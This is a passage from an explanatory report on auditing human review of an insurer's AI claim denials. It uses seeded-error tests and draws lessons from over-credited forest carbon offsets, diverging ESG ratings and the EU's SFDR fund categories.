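| Wrong denials overturned | 375 | 75 |
| Correct denials overturned by mistake | 125 | 425 |
| Wrong denials sent to customers | 125 | 425 |

The published figure is 0.5% in every column, but if reviewers never overturn a correct denial, Insurer B sends out 17 times as many wrong denials as Insurer A. If the two AI systems are equally good, Insurer B sends out more than three times as many, and most of its overrides are mistakes.

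An override rate depends on the quality of the AI as well as the care of the reviewers, so a higher rate is not necessarily better. Insurer B's rate would rise if it installed a worse AI, and Insurer A's would fall if it improved its AI, even if the reviewers at both companies were exactly as careful as before.

The seeded test measures *d* directly, but the number of errors the review prevented also depends on *e*, and estimating *e* requires a baseline.

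### Designing a seeded-error test

The test needs correct denials as well as wrong ones, because a reviewer who overturned every denial would catch all 200 seeded errors and still be useless as a check. The insurer should have a second person re-examine a random sample of ordinary denials and overrides, and publish the share of correct denials that reviewers overturned alongside the share of errors they caught.

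The seeded errors also have to be rare. People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. If the insurer put all 200 errors into one day's 400 files, half the files would contain one, and the handlers would soon notice. Spread over 250 working days, the errors would appear less than once a day on average. *Counting the Bandages* warns that seeded defects can overstate detection, and its experiment could not show what happens when errors are very rare.

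Realistic test errors are harder to produce than rare ones. A misspelled name or a payment limit with an extra zero tests only whether the handler is paying attention. Past denials that an outside reviewer overturned make better test cases, with the names and dates changed, because the AI made those mistakes and at least one person missed them. If a handler misses a seeded case, the insurer must remove it before a letter goes out.

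Seeded errors should enter the process before any step that decides which files people see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the insurer later sends its handlers only the denials the AI is uncertain about, they will never see the mistakes the AI made with confidence. A seeded error that never reaches a handler should count as missed.

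The number of seeded errors matters when the results are less extreme than in the example. With 20 seeded errors, a team that caught three would have the same 15% score as Insurer B, but the plausible range for its true catch rate would run from about 5% to 36%, which is too wide to distinguish a poor team from a mediocre one.

It matters who runs the test, because an insurer that picks its own seeded errors can pick easy ones. The result also becomes outdated, as claims handlers may gradually become less attentive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on a similar drift among judges in Kentucky, who changed their decisions after the state introduced a risk score but later moved back towards their old habits. Spreading the seeded errors over the year lets the insurer see a decline within months, although each quarter's 50 cases give a rougher estimate than the full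 200.

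## Setting the baseline: how carbon offsets were overstated

The insurer can't say how many wrong denials its reviewers prevented without knowing how many its AI would have sent out alone. Sellers of forest carbon credits have to make a similar estimate of how much forest would have been cleared without their projects. Over the past several years, researchers have checked those estimates against clearing in unprotected forests, and most of the estimates were far too high.

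### How a forest credit is calculated

For a project that protects a forest from clearing, the calculation is:

credits = (baseline loss − observed loss) × carbon per hectare − deductions

The baseline loss is the area the developer predicts people would have cleared without the project. The observed loss is measured mainly from satellite images. Carbon per hectare is the carbon dioxide, in tonnes, that clearing one hectare would release. One deduction is for leakage, which occurs when loggers or farmers kept out of the project clear forest elsewhere. The other is for reversal, when fire or later clearing releases the carbon after the developer has sold the credits. Many projects cover reversal by putting some of their credits into a shared "buffer pool" that works like insurance.

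A hypothetical project covers 10,000 hectares of forest, where clearing releases 400 tonnes per hectare. The developer predicts that 2% of the forest would be lost each year without the project. Satellite images show an actual loss of 0.5% a year, while similar forest without a project loses 0.6%.

| One year, before deductions | Developer's baseline | Matched unprotected forest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the project | 200 hectares | 60 hectares |
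| Observed loss | 50 hectares | 50 hectares |
| Loss avoided | 150 hectares | 10 hectares |
| Credits | 60,000 | 4,000 |

The developer claims 15 times as many credits as the project earned, although the satellite images and the carbon measurements are correct. Each tenth of a percentage point added to the baseline adds 4,000 credits, which is the project's true total. Estimates by researchers who check such claims are just as sensitive to the baseline. If the matched forest had lost 0.7% instead of 0.6%, the project would have earned 8,000 credits.

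The deductions are usually too small to make up for an inflated baseline. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 75 projects. On average, the projects deducted 2.6% for leakage from people moving their clearing elsewhere and 4.4% for leakage from clearing that shifted through the market. Research on the forest sector puts average leakage at 39.6%, with estimates ranging from −10% to 100%. Even a 39.6% deduction would leave the example project with about 36,000 credits.

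### The investigation of January 2023

On 18 January 2023 the Guardian reported that more than 90% of the rainforest credits sold under the standard of Verra, the world's largest carbon credit certifier, were "worthless". It investigated with the German weekly Die Zeit and the journalism non-profit SourceMaterial, according to Carbon Brief's *Cropped 25 January 2023* (2023). The credits came from REDD+ projects, a category whose name stands for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation.

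The journalists relied on three scientific studies and their own calculations. Thales West, a former project developer and auditor, led two of the studies, and Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño led the third. The journalists concluded that 94% of the credits from 29 of the 36 projects in West's studies should never have been approved, and that baselines were inflated by about 400% for 32 of the 40 projects in Guizar-Coutiño's study.

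Verra, a non-profit based in Washington, published a technical review on 31 January and announced it in *Patently unreliable* (2023). Two of its complaints about the journalism were reasonable. The journalists had not published their calculations, so nobody could check them. Verra also objected that they had compared Guizar-Coutiño's results with forecasts developers made before the projects began, although Verra issues credits later and usually in smaller numbers.

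### What West and colleagues measured

One of West's two studies was still an unreviewed preprint in January. *Science* published the final version, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023), that August. The study examined 26 project sites in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia.

The researchers compared each project site with similar places that had no project, instead of relying on the developers' predictions. For each site, they placed 1,000 circles at random across the country and looked for those with similar terrain, tree cover, distance from towns and recent clearing nearby. They then combined a few of these circles into a weighted average, called a synthetic control, whose forest loss matched the site's before the project started. The project's estimated benefit is how much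 less forest the site loses than its control once the project is running, so if both lose forest at the same pace, the project has had no visible effect. Unlike a forecast made in advance, the control also reflects political and economic changes after the project starts.

West and colleagues tested each control by fitting it to the early pre-project years and checking whether it also matched the later pre-project years. In their preprint, they started with 31 sites and dropped five where the match was poor.

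Eight of the 26 sites showed some evidence of reduced clearing. Eighteen projects had published enough data to compare credits, and their developers had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. Mongabay, an environmental news site, reported that only 6.1% of these credits corresponded to extra emission reductions, while 68% came from projects that had not significantly reduced clearing. By November 2021, buyers had used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their own emissions, almost three times the projects' total reduction as estimated in the preprint.

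### How Verra's objections have fared

Verra rejected the published paper as well. In *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), it pointed out that West's team had analysed only 24 of Verra's 93 registered forest projects, which it considered too few to condemn the rest. The objection was fair at the time, but larger studies have since reached similar conclusions.

In October 2025, *Science* published a study of 52 projects by a different team, led by Tang. Only 19% of the projects met their reported emissions targets, according to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre whose scientist Jonathan Chase was a co-author. The projects covered 66 separate areas. Clearing was significantly lower than expected in 21 of these areas and higher than in the matched controls in 11. For the 48 projects with public credit data, Tang's team estimated that about 35 million of the 228 million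 credits issued by the end of 2022, or about 15%, represented real reductions. iDiv gives the share of "tradable" credits as 13.2% and does not explain the difference.

Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, combined six evaluations covering 44 projects, or 45% of those producing credits by 2020. Together the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided clearing as the evaluations supported, with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 26.5. Swinfield's team used the figures that developers had certified to receive credits, so Verra's complaint about early forecasts does not apply. Members of the team had worked on five of the six evaluations, which limits the synthesis's independence. The sixth, Tang's study, also found that most credits were unsupported.

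Verra objected mainly to the control areas, arguing that West's team had matched sites on physical features such as slope and distance from towns but ignored local causes of clearing such as farming practices and access to markets. *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023) describes a Congolese project in dense rainforest for which three of the four control areas were mostly savanna. The whole project was inside a logging concession, but none of the control land was. When Mitchard's team removed a single step from the matching procedure, the results for seven sites reversed. One co-author was affiliated with an advisory group at Verra, but anyone can check the examples, and they are good reason to distrust West's finding for any single project.

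They do much less to explain the overall excess. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, asked how strong an overlooked local cause would have to be to justify the developers' claims. The 23 projects they compared had claimed 3.9 times too much in total. They measured the strength of a possible overlooked cause against accessibility (travel time to the nearest town), the strongest influence they could measure. Five projects had claimed less than they achieved, and an overlooked cause as strong as accessibility would justify the claims of only five more. A cause twice as strong would bring the total to 15 of the 23, and one three times as strong to 17. Nobody has identified a cause that strong, and the projects with the largest discrepancies would have claimed too much even if one existed.

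Verra and Mitchard's team also criticised the satellite data, because a global map that misses clearing in the control areas makes the projects look less useful than they are. Mitchard and colleagues calculated that in drier parts of Africa the map West's team had used could hide 89% of a project's benefit. Swinfield's team tested the general objection with a European Union map. Inside 36 projects it showed a median forest loss of 0.26% a year, against 0.17% on the developers' own maps, so it was not missing clearing that the developers had found. With a broader definition of forest, the two sets of figures did not differ significantly. The test could not cover the developers' comparison areas, because the project documents do not report loss rates there, and it did not use the map Mitchard had criticised. The objection therefore still has some merit for dry African forests.

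Mitchard's team also found what it regarded as two calculation errors. Correcting them would raise the share of credits backed by real reductions from 6.1% to 9.8%, still leaving about nine in ten unbacked.

### Real benefits and excess credits

Verra preferred the earlier study by Guizar-Coutiño, published in 2022, which found that 40 projects had cut deforestation by 47% compared with similar forest. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of the research, adds that the reductions were small in absolute terms. The preprint by West's team gives the average rates as roughly 0.2% a year inside the projects and 0.4% outside. Halving the loss is a real achievement, but a developer that had predicted a loss of 2% a year would have claimed 1.8 percentage points of avoided clearing, nine times the actual 0.2.

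Later research shows the same distinction. In the synthesis by Swinfield and colleagues, 36 of the 44 projects reduced clearing, though only 12 of the reductions were statistically significant. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru achieved more than they had claimed. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that clearing fell by up to 99% at one Brazilian site in the Tang study.

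The excess was also concentrated in a few projects. Without the nine that issued the most credits, the total claim falls from 10.7 times the supported amount to about four times. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* quotes Swinfield's co-author Julia Jones as saying that "bad credits" do not necessarily mean "bad projects". But that distinction doesn't help a company that used the credits to cancel its own emissions, because most of the tonnes it paid for were never saved.

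### How developers arrived at high baselines

Under the old rules, a developer usually chose a "reference area" where the forest faced similar pressures, measured past clearing there, and used a model to predict future clearing inside the project. A higher prediction earned the developer more credits. Nobody could later prove the prediction wrong by observation, because it described what would have happened without the project. Verra and other certifiers typically collect a fee for each credit, and developers hired the auditors who approved the baselines.

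Project 958 in Peru shows how a plausible reference area can be misleading. The reference area was right next to the project but much less remote. Swinfield's team found that travel time to healthcare averaged 13.8 hours from the reference area and 25.5 hours from the project. The reference area was also less forested, at 78% compared with 95%. People clear forest they can reach, so the neighbouring land was a poor guide to what would happen inside the project. Across the 17 projects that published maps, the reference areas lost a median of 0.69% of their forest a year, while the researchers' matched areas lost 0.41%. With so few projects, that difference was not statistically significant. Calyx Global, a firm that rates carbon credits, writes in *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD* that developers managed to "gerrymander" their reference areas despite the rules.

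The forecasts added further error. West and his 2025 co-authors cite an examination of nine projects in which the best model scored 11.7 out of 100 for reproducing past clearing, and three scored below 1. For the 17 projects with maps, Swinfield's team attributed about 57% of the excess to the choice of reference area and about 78% to forecasting. These shares total more than 100% because the developers' own maps recorded less clearing, which lowered their claims. The team stressed that the split is very uncertain.

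Some developers may have made honest mistakes. West's team suggested that alarming past trends could have misled them, and that baselines fixed for ten years could not reflect later changes. The team also suspected that some developers inflated baselines to sell more credits. The studies cannot separate the two explanations, but developers had a financial incentive to make high estimates in either case. Some projects in Swinfield's study could have used approved methods that would have produced more credible numbers, but their developers used others.

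### Taking the baseline away from the seller

Verra has since replaced its method for this type of project with one called VM0048, under which Verra supplies the data for the baseline. Verra starts with the average past clearing across a whole state or country, then uses a risk map to allocate part of the expected loss to each project. Developers must use these maps. Swinfield's team considers this a substantial improvement because developers no longer choose their own reference areas and the analysts who produce the data have no direct stake in the number of credits.

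There is almost no evidence yet of how well Verra's VM0048 method works. Verra finished the first final maps, for two Brazilian states, in June 2025, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra operationalises flagship REDD+ methodology in first two jurisdictions* (2025). In April 2026, two and a half years after Verra released the method, Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) described the first credits as about to be issued. Verra expected Guatemala's final map in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *REDD projects in many major geographies now able to move ahead*.

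An older programme in California gives some idea of what to expect. The state's regulator based the baseline for most forest-management projects on the average carbon stored in a region's forests, so sellers could not pick a reference area, but they could still pick the project's location. Some chose land with a mix of tree species that the regional average represented badly, as *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits* explains. They could then earn credits for carbon that the land would probably have held anyway. Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, estimated that 29.4% of the credits they analysed were excess. That is much less than the excess in the tropical projects, but the Californian projects concerned forest management, so the two are not directly comparable.

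VM0048 could have a similar weakness. It still assumes that the recent past predicts the future, and Swinfield and colleagues cite research in which such predictions differed from actual clearing by as much as 100%. If developers or governments join mainly where they expect clearing to fall, they will receive too many credits. Swinfield's team would prefer to calculate credits afterwards, from what happened in matched forest. Verra has warned that researchers can also choose convenient comparisons, and West's team acknowledged that someone could damage a control area to make a project look better. Whoever runs such a system would have to set the matching rules before seeing the results.

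The market's other main reform is a quality label from the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which assesses crediting methods. The Council has approved VM0048, but some of its technical experts resigned after disputed decisions about REDD+ methods. ESG News' *Verra Issues First CCP Labeled Forest Carbon Credits Under Updated IFM Methodology* reports 18,326 labelled credits for a forest-management project in the Appalachian region of the United States. The project's baseline is updated with new data instead of staying fixed. Verra's 2023 review said that Verra was adopting synthetic controls in the method the project uses. One small project of a different type cannot show whether the label identifies reliable tropical forest credits.

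### The insurer's baseline

Suppose the insurer now claims that human review prevented 2,000 wrongful denials last year. It assumed that 5% of the AI's 100,000 proposed denials were wrong, or 5,000 cases, and subtracted the 3,000 wrongful denials that a check found among the final decisions. Independent claims experts then re-judge the AI's proposals from the company's logs and find that 3.2% were wrong, or 3,200 cases, so the reviewers prevented only 200 wrongful denials. The insurer counted the remaining errors correctly, but its assumed error rate led it to overstate the reviewers' effect tenfold.

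The insurer could have arrived at the 5% error rate without making up data. It might have measured the rate on complicated injury claims and applied it to every claim, much as offset developers used deforestation rates from forests that were easier to reach. Or it might have kept using the error rate of a model it had replaced.

The insurer's claim is easier to check than a forest developer's because the log records the AI's proposal before a reviewer opens the file. A denial can count as prevented only if a reviewer overturned it. If reviewers overturned 500 denials during the year, they cannot have prevented 2,000 wrongful ones. An outsider can check this without estimating the AI's error rate.

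Re-judging the overturned denials is also more precise than subtracting one estimate from another. If the experts re-judged a random sample of 1,000 AI proposals and found 3.2% wrong, the 95% interval would run from about 2.1% to 4.3%, or between 2,100 and 4,300 errors in the full 100,000. That would be enough to reject the insurer's 5%, but far too imprecise to detect 200 prevented errors. If the experts re-judged all 500 overturned denials and found that the AI had got 200 wrong, they would have counted the prevented errors directly. The experts should not know which denials the handlers overturned, so the insurer would have to mix those files with others. The insurer should also define a "wrongful" denial before the experts start, since a looser definition would raise the count of prevented errors.

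The log only shows what the AI proposed when the insurer knew that people would check its output. Without reviewers, the insurer might have set the AI to deny fewer claims or sent difficult cases straight to staff. The reviewers prevented 200 errors in this particular system, but the benefit compared with a well-designed system without reviewers could be smaller.

If a regulator simplified matters by setting one standard AI error rate for all insurers, it would repeat California's mistake. With a standard rate of 4%, this insurer could claim to have prevented 1,000 wrongful denials, even though its AI never proposed 800 of them. A better rule would require each insurer to keep the AI's original proposals and let a reviewer it does not choose judge them again.

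## Scoring companies: why ESG raters disagree

An investor comparing 40 insurers would probably want a score for each one's oversight of AI, much like an ESG rating. But a company's ESG rating often depends on which agency issues it.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared 2014 ratings of the same 924 companies from six agencies (KLD, MSCI, Moody's ESG, Refinitiv, S&P Global and Sustainalytics). Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two agencies' scores rise and fall together perfectly. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99.

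Some companies in Sustainalytics' top 10% scored below average with other rating agencies. The agencies agreed most about environmental conduct, with an average correlation of 0.53, and least about governance, at 0.30. Human oversight of AI is largely a matter of governance, so the low agreement there is discouraging for anyone who wants to rate it.

Credit raters have an easier task than ESG raters because they all estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and anyone can later see whether it did. No comparable event shows whether an ESG score was right.

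### Scope, measurement and weight

Berg and his co-authors distinguish three reasons why two agencies may disagree. The agencies may consider different topics (scope), use different evidence for the same topic (measurement), or give the same topic different importance (weight).

Suppose two agencies, Rater 1 and Rater 2, score AI oversight at three insurers. Both cover human review and staff training, but only Rater 2 also considers how insurers handle customer appeals. Rater 1 judges human review by the quality of the written policy, while Rater 2 judges it by the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

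| Score out of 100 | Insurer X | Insurer Y | Insurer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written review policy (Rater 1 only) | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Planted errors caught (Rater 2 only) | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Staff training (both raters) | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| Customer appeals (Rater 2 only) | 40 | 90 | 20 |

Rater 1 weights review and training equally. The next table starts with Rater 1's ratings and changes one part of the method at a time until the method matches Rater 2's.

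| | Insurer X | Insurer Y | Insurer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1's rating** | **75** | **60** | **40** |
| Measurement: use planted errors instead of the written policy | 40 | 60 | 65 |
| Weight: raise review from 50% to 60% | 36 | 58 | 70 |
| Scope: add appeals as half the total, giving **Rater 2's rating** | **38** | **74** | **45** |

Rater 1 ranks Insurer X first and Rater 2 ranks it last, although neither made an arithmetic error. Taking the steps in a different order would change the size of each step but not the final ratings.

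Real ratings are harder to break down because each agency organises its data differently. Refinitiv used 282 indicators, while Moody's ESG used 38. Berg's team sorted all 709 indicators from the six agencies into 64 categories, such as water, corruption and product safety, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They then used regression to estimate how much weight each agency gave each category. The resulting formulas explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the agencies' ratings.

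For any company and any pair of agencies, the team could then write:

difference between ratings = scope part + measurement part + weight part

The scope part comes from categories that only one of the agencies covers. The team found the measurement part by applying the same weights to both agencies' scores in the categories they share. The weight part is the remainder. Across all pairs of agencies, measurement contributed 56% of the divergence, scope 38% and weight 6%.

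ESG ratings diverge mostly because agencies reach different conclusions about the same topic. Different weights account for very little of the divergence, although investors who disagree about whether climate matters more than labour rights can reasonably want them. Anyone can look up whether a company's chair is also its chief executive, yet the agencies' scores on that item had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, Sustainalytics' and Moody's scores had a negative correlation, so a company that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

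The exact percentages depend on the method. With 26 broader categories, measurement's share rose to 60%. With another statistical technique, scope mattered as much as measurement. Matching only identical indicators would have left the agencies with nothing in common, and scope would have explained all of the divergence. The shares also vary by pair. Scope contributed 12% of the divergence between Sustainalytics and Refinitiv but 81% between KLD and MSCI, which belong to the same company. The small role of weights is a steadier result, since it held under both statistical techniques. Two agencies that agreed on how much human review should count towards an insurer's score would therefore probably still disagree about the score.

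### The rater effect

Some of the measurement disagreement follows a pattern that Berg and colleagues call the rater effect, in which an agency that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in others. Psychologists call the same bias the halo effect. The company being rated explained 22% of the variation in category scores, and the agency's general tendency to favour or mark down that particular company explained another 15 to 16%.

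The team did not establish the cause. One possibility is that agencies assign analysts to companies instead of topics, so an analyst's general impression of a company affects its score on each item. The team also learned from S&P Global that some agencies refuse to give a good score on any question a company leaves unanswered, whatever the company does in practice. A company that fills in questionnaires diligently would then score well on all topics.

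An analyst who admires an insurer's AI ethics board might likewise give its claims review the benefit of the doubt. An agency could guard against this by having one analyst judge the claims review at every insurer, with the company names removed. That could reduce bias from an analyst's opinion of the company, but it would not change the effect of a rule that penalises blank answers.

The rater effect also limits what investors gain by averaging several ratings. Averaging reduces random errors, but a consistent bias towards a company can remain.

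The ratings do contain some common information. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) uses up to seven agencies' scores to isolate what an eighth has in common with them, and estimates that more than 60% of a score is noise. But what the agencies have in common need not be true. If two agencies copy "a human reviews every decision" from an insurer's annual report, they will agree about the insurer's oversight even if the sentence is false.

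### More disclosure, more disagreement

*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more about their conduct, though more disclosure might be expected to make ratings more consistent. Disagreement also grew when the same company increased its disclosure. The study covered ratings of 5,637 companies by MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics from 2004 to 2016, and measured disclosure using a score from the data company Bloomberg.

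Companies choose how much to disclose, so the correlation alone could reflect some other difference between them. The researchers also looked at countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure compulsory at different times. After a mandate, disagreement about the affected companies rose relative to disagreement about companies elsewhere. This is better evidence that disclosure itself increased disagreement, although it still assumes that disagreement would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups.

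They attribute this to agencies filling gaps in similar ways. When a company says nothing about an important issue, agencies tend to assume the worst, and on a minor issue they assume average performance. Once the company publishes, for example, an injury rate, each agency has to decide whether it is good.

The same could easily happen with human oversight. The insurer's handlers caught 65% of the planted errors. One agency might praise the insurer for catching more than its competitors do, while another might mark it down for missing 35%. There is no accepted standard for deciding which is right. Before the insurer published its test, both agencies might have given it the same low score for disclosing no results.

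Rising disagreement is therefore a poor reason to discourage disclosure. Policyholders could learn little about the insurer from the agencies' earlier agreement, but they can learn something from the 65% figure however the agencies interpret it. A regulator that requires the figure should also specify how to run the test and publish all insurers' results together, so that agencies at least have the same comparison.

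Christensen and colleagues found that environmental and social topics, more than governance, drove the link between disclosure and disagreement. They suggest that investors and agencies largely agree on what good governance looks like. *Aggregate Confusion* casts doubt on that explanation, because it found that raters' scores correlated less on governance than on environmental or social topics. Both findings can be true, since the first concerns how disagreement changes with disclosure and the second concerns its overall level, but anyone rating AI governance should not assume that the standards are already settled.

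### Who pays the raters, and scores that change later

Because investors pay for most ESG ratings, a company cannot easily shop around for a flattering score. But agencies have other business. Christensen's team notes that MSCI uses its ESG data to build stock indices and that Sustainalytics sells advisory services. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) reports a study by Tang and colleagues, which found that MSCI gave higher scores to companies connected to it through shared institutional investors. Because that finding concerns ownership, it does not show that agencies inflate the scores of companies that buy their services, but it is a reason to investigate whether they do.

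An agency can also sell more ratings to investors if high scores appear to predict high returns. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner examined whether this had affected Refinitiv's scores. They downloaded its 2011 to 2017 ratings in September 2018 and again in September 2020. Between the two downloads, Refinitiv announced a new method and applied it to past years as well. The median score was 18% lower in the later version, and only 70% of the entries in the top tenth were the same.

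In the original data, companies with high environmental and social scores did not go on to earn noticeably better stock returns. In the rewritten data, each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with returns 0.94 percentage points a year higher. An investor testing a strategy on the rewritten data would have seen a profit that nobody could have made using the scores available at the time.

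The researchers argue, from indirect evidence, that Refinitiv had an incentive to strengthen this link. Refinitiv had also started giving zero instead of half marks to companies that did not report a figure, an ordinary change of method that could lower many scores. That change does not obviously explain why companies whose shares had done well in a given year tended to gain in the environmental and social scores for that year.

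Refinitiv continued to change its historical scores without announcing it. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of them changed, although only 6% of companies had any change in their underlying data. Refinitiv ranks companies against their peers, so correcting one company's data can change other companies' scores, which may explain part of the difference. Refinitiv had told customers in March 2020 that it would freeze scores more than three years old. In January 2021 it began offering unaltered past data as an extra subscription.

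A company's oversight score could change in the same way. If an agency adopts a stricter test in 2028 and recalculates its 2026 scores, an insurer could appear to have had better or worse oversight in 2026 than anyone reported at the time. Agencies should keep every score as first published, with its date and method version, and show any recalculated score beside it.

### How the choice of rating affects who looks like a greenwasher

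Researchers often use ratings to detect companies whose claims exceed their conduct, and disagreement between raters carries over into their results. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026) studied 200 large European companies in energy, materials, industry and utilities in 2023. It defined greenwashing as the gap between a company's environmental disclosure and its emissions performance:

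gap = standardised disclosure score − standardised emissions performance

A positive gap means that the company looks better on disclosure than on emissions, compared with others in its sector. The researchers first used the climate score from CDP, an organisation that grades companies' answers to an environmental questionnaire. Companies in major stock indices such as the FTSE 100 had gaps 0.78 standard deviations wider than other companies, after controlling for the other factors in the model. When the researchers replaced the CDP score with the environmental score from LSEG's ratings (formerly Refinitiv's), using the same companies and emissions, the index effect fell to 0.02, or practically zero.

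The two versions of the gap had a correlation of 0.54. This overstates how well the two ratings agree, because both versions subtract the same emissions figure. Two ratings unrelated to each other or to emissions would still produce gaps with a correlation of 0.5. An investor looking for the worst greenwashers would therefore get substantially different lists depending on which rating they used.

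The relationship with renewable energy was more stable, and companies that used more of it had smaller gaps under either rating (coefficients of −0.31 and −0.26). The study covers a single year and cannot show that buying renewable energy made companies more honest. It suggests that measures of physical activity are a safer basis for judging claims than another organisation's disclosure score. For the insurer, the equivalent measures would be the number of handlers, the time they spend on files and the share of planted errors they catch.

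### Whether regulators should impose a standard score

Some critics of ESG ratings want a standard method, and others want to measure only carbon emissions. Berg and colleagues oppose both in *The Signal in the Noise*. They warn that a standard rating would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate, and would remove the incentive to develop a better one.

They give the example of discrimination at work. If regulators judged companies by the share of managers from disadvantaged groups, a company could reach the required share and still mistreat the people it promoted. Carbon emissions are also harder to measure than they appear. In Trucost, a widely used database, about 80% of the figures for companies' direct emissions and emissions from purchased energy are estimates, as are about 95% of the figures for supply chain emissions.

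Combining topics creates another problem. Most agencies' methods come close to a weighted average, which lets a company make up for bad conduct in one area with good conduct in another. Under Rater 2's method, an insurer whose reviewers caught none of the planted errors would still score 70 if it had perfect marks for training and appeals, well above Insurer Z, whose reviewers caught 90%. A minimum catch rate would prevent this, but someone would have to choose the minimum.

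Berg's team proposes standardising what companies disclose while leaving agencies free to interpret it. Agencies would have to explain their methods and report results under common categories, so that customers could see where two ratings differ and replace one agency's data on water, for example, with another's. Investment firms that use such data helped fund the research and stand to benefit from cheaper and more comparable data, though that does not make the argument wrong.

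Christensen's results challenge this plan, since compulsory disclosure increased disagreement. *The Signal in the Noise* replies that agencies with common data would differ in their opinions rather than dispute facts. That is plausible, but the mandates Christensen's team studied were broad, and the results do not show what would happen if companies had to publish the same precisely defined figures. Open methods also have a drawback, because a company that knows exactly how an agency calculates its score knows which figures to make look better.

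The European Union has taken a similar approach to the one Berg's team recommends. Its ESG ratings regulation (Regulation 2024/3005), which has applied since July 2026, sets rules on agencies' methods and conflicts of interest but does not prescribe the scores they give companies. The UK's regime follows the same principle. Neither is designed to make agencies agree, so continued disagreement would not by itself mean that the rules had failed.

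For human oversight, the case for standardising the underlying test is stronger than for standardising the score. Rating agencies can disagree about how much a 65% catch rate should count, but they should know how the insurer measured it.

### Ratings of AI companies

Outside organisations already rate the companies that develop AI models. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades developers on their safety practices. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much they disclose about their models. SaferAI, another non-profit, rates how they manage risk. None of them tests whether a claims handler catches an AI's mistakes.

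The ratings cover different topics, so two of them can disagree without either being wrong. A developer that openly admits it has few safeguards deserves a good mark for transparency and a poor one for safety. *Aggregate Confusion* would call this a difference of scope. It would be more worrying if two of the ratings judged the same safeguard and reached opposite conclusions.

Comparing their overall rankings tells an investor little, because so few companies develop the most advanced models. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation:

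*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of companies in both rankings and *d* is the difference between a company's two positions. Suppose two ratings rank the same five companies identically, except that the first and second are swapped, as are the fourth and fifth. Four companies each move by one position, so Σ*d*² is 4 and *ρ* is 0.8. That is well above the average for ESG ratings, although that average uses a different measure of correlation. But five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, and eight of those would produce a correlation of 0.8 or higher, so two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 7% of the time.

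Two organisations' ratings could match perfectly just because both had read the same company documents. If the organisations published a score for each safeguard, with the evidence behind it, readers could check whether the ratings agree for good reasons.

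## Sorting products into labelled classes: the EU's sustainable fund categories

An ESG rating places a company on a scale, whereas a classification sorts products into those that qualify and those that don't. This is easier for buyers to use, and it gives sellers a strong reason to get their products into the better class. The EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) introduced classes of this kind for investment funds in 2021, though the EU did not mean them as labels.

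### Disclosure rules that became labels

The SFDR sorts funds by what their managers must disclose. Article 8 covers funds that "promote environmental or social characteristics", and Article 9 covers funds with a "sustainable investment objective" (Sustainable Investor, *Significant Article 9 Downgrade in Q4 2022*, 2023). The industry calls the rest Article 6 funds, after the provision that requires managers to explain how they account for sustainability risks or why they consider those risks irrelevant.

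Fund sellers soon called Article 8 funds "light green" and Article 9 funds "dark green", and investors read the article numbers as grades, though none of the articles was written as a mark of quality. Each manager decided which article applied to its own fund. National Law Review's *Council Position on SFDR Reform Agreed* (2026) reports a widely recognised concern that the SFDR became "a quasi-labelling regime" in practice.

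Funds could easily qualify for Article 8 instead of Article 6. In July 2021 the European Commission answered questions from the EU's financial supervisors, and Linklaters' *EU SFDR* (2021) noted that the answers defined "promotion" very broadly. By the end of 2022, Article 8 and Article 9 funds together held €4.6 trillion, or 55% of the market, according to Morningstar's quarterly review, *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds* (2023). Most of that money was in Article 8 funds, so savers could learn very little from the label.

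### The downgrades of late 2022

The Commission's answers of July 2021 were much stricter about Article 9 funds, which could make only sustainable investments, with limited exceptions (law firm Debevoise, *European Commission Q&A on Sustainable Finance Disclosures Regulation*, 2021). Most managers did not act for over a year. In the summer of 2022 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national financial regulators, repeated that Article 9 funds should hold only sustainable investments, apart from cash and assets used for hedging. More detailed disclosure standards were due to take effect on 1 January 2023, and *Passives’ Article 9 market share shrinks in Q4 shake-up* (Kenway, 2023) linked the downgrades to managers' preparations for that deadline.

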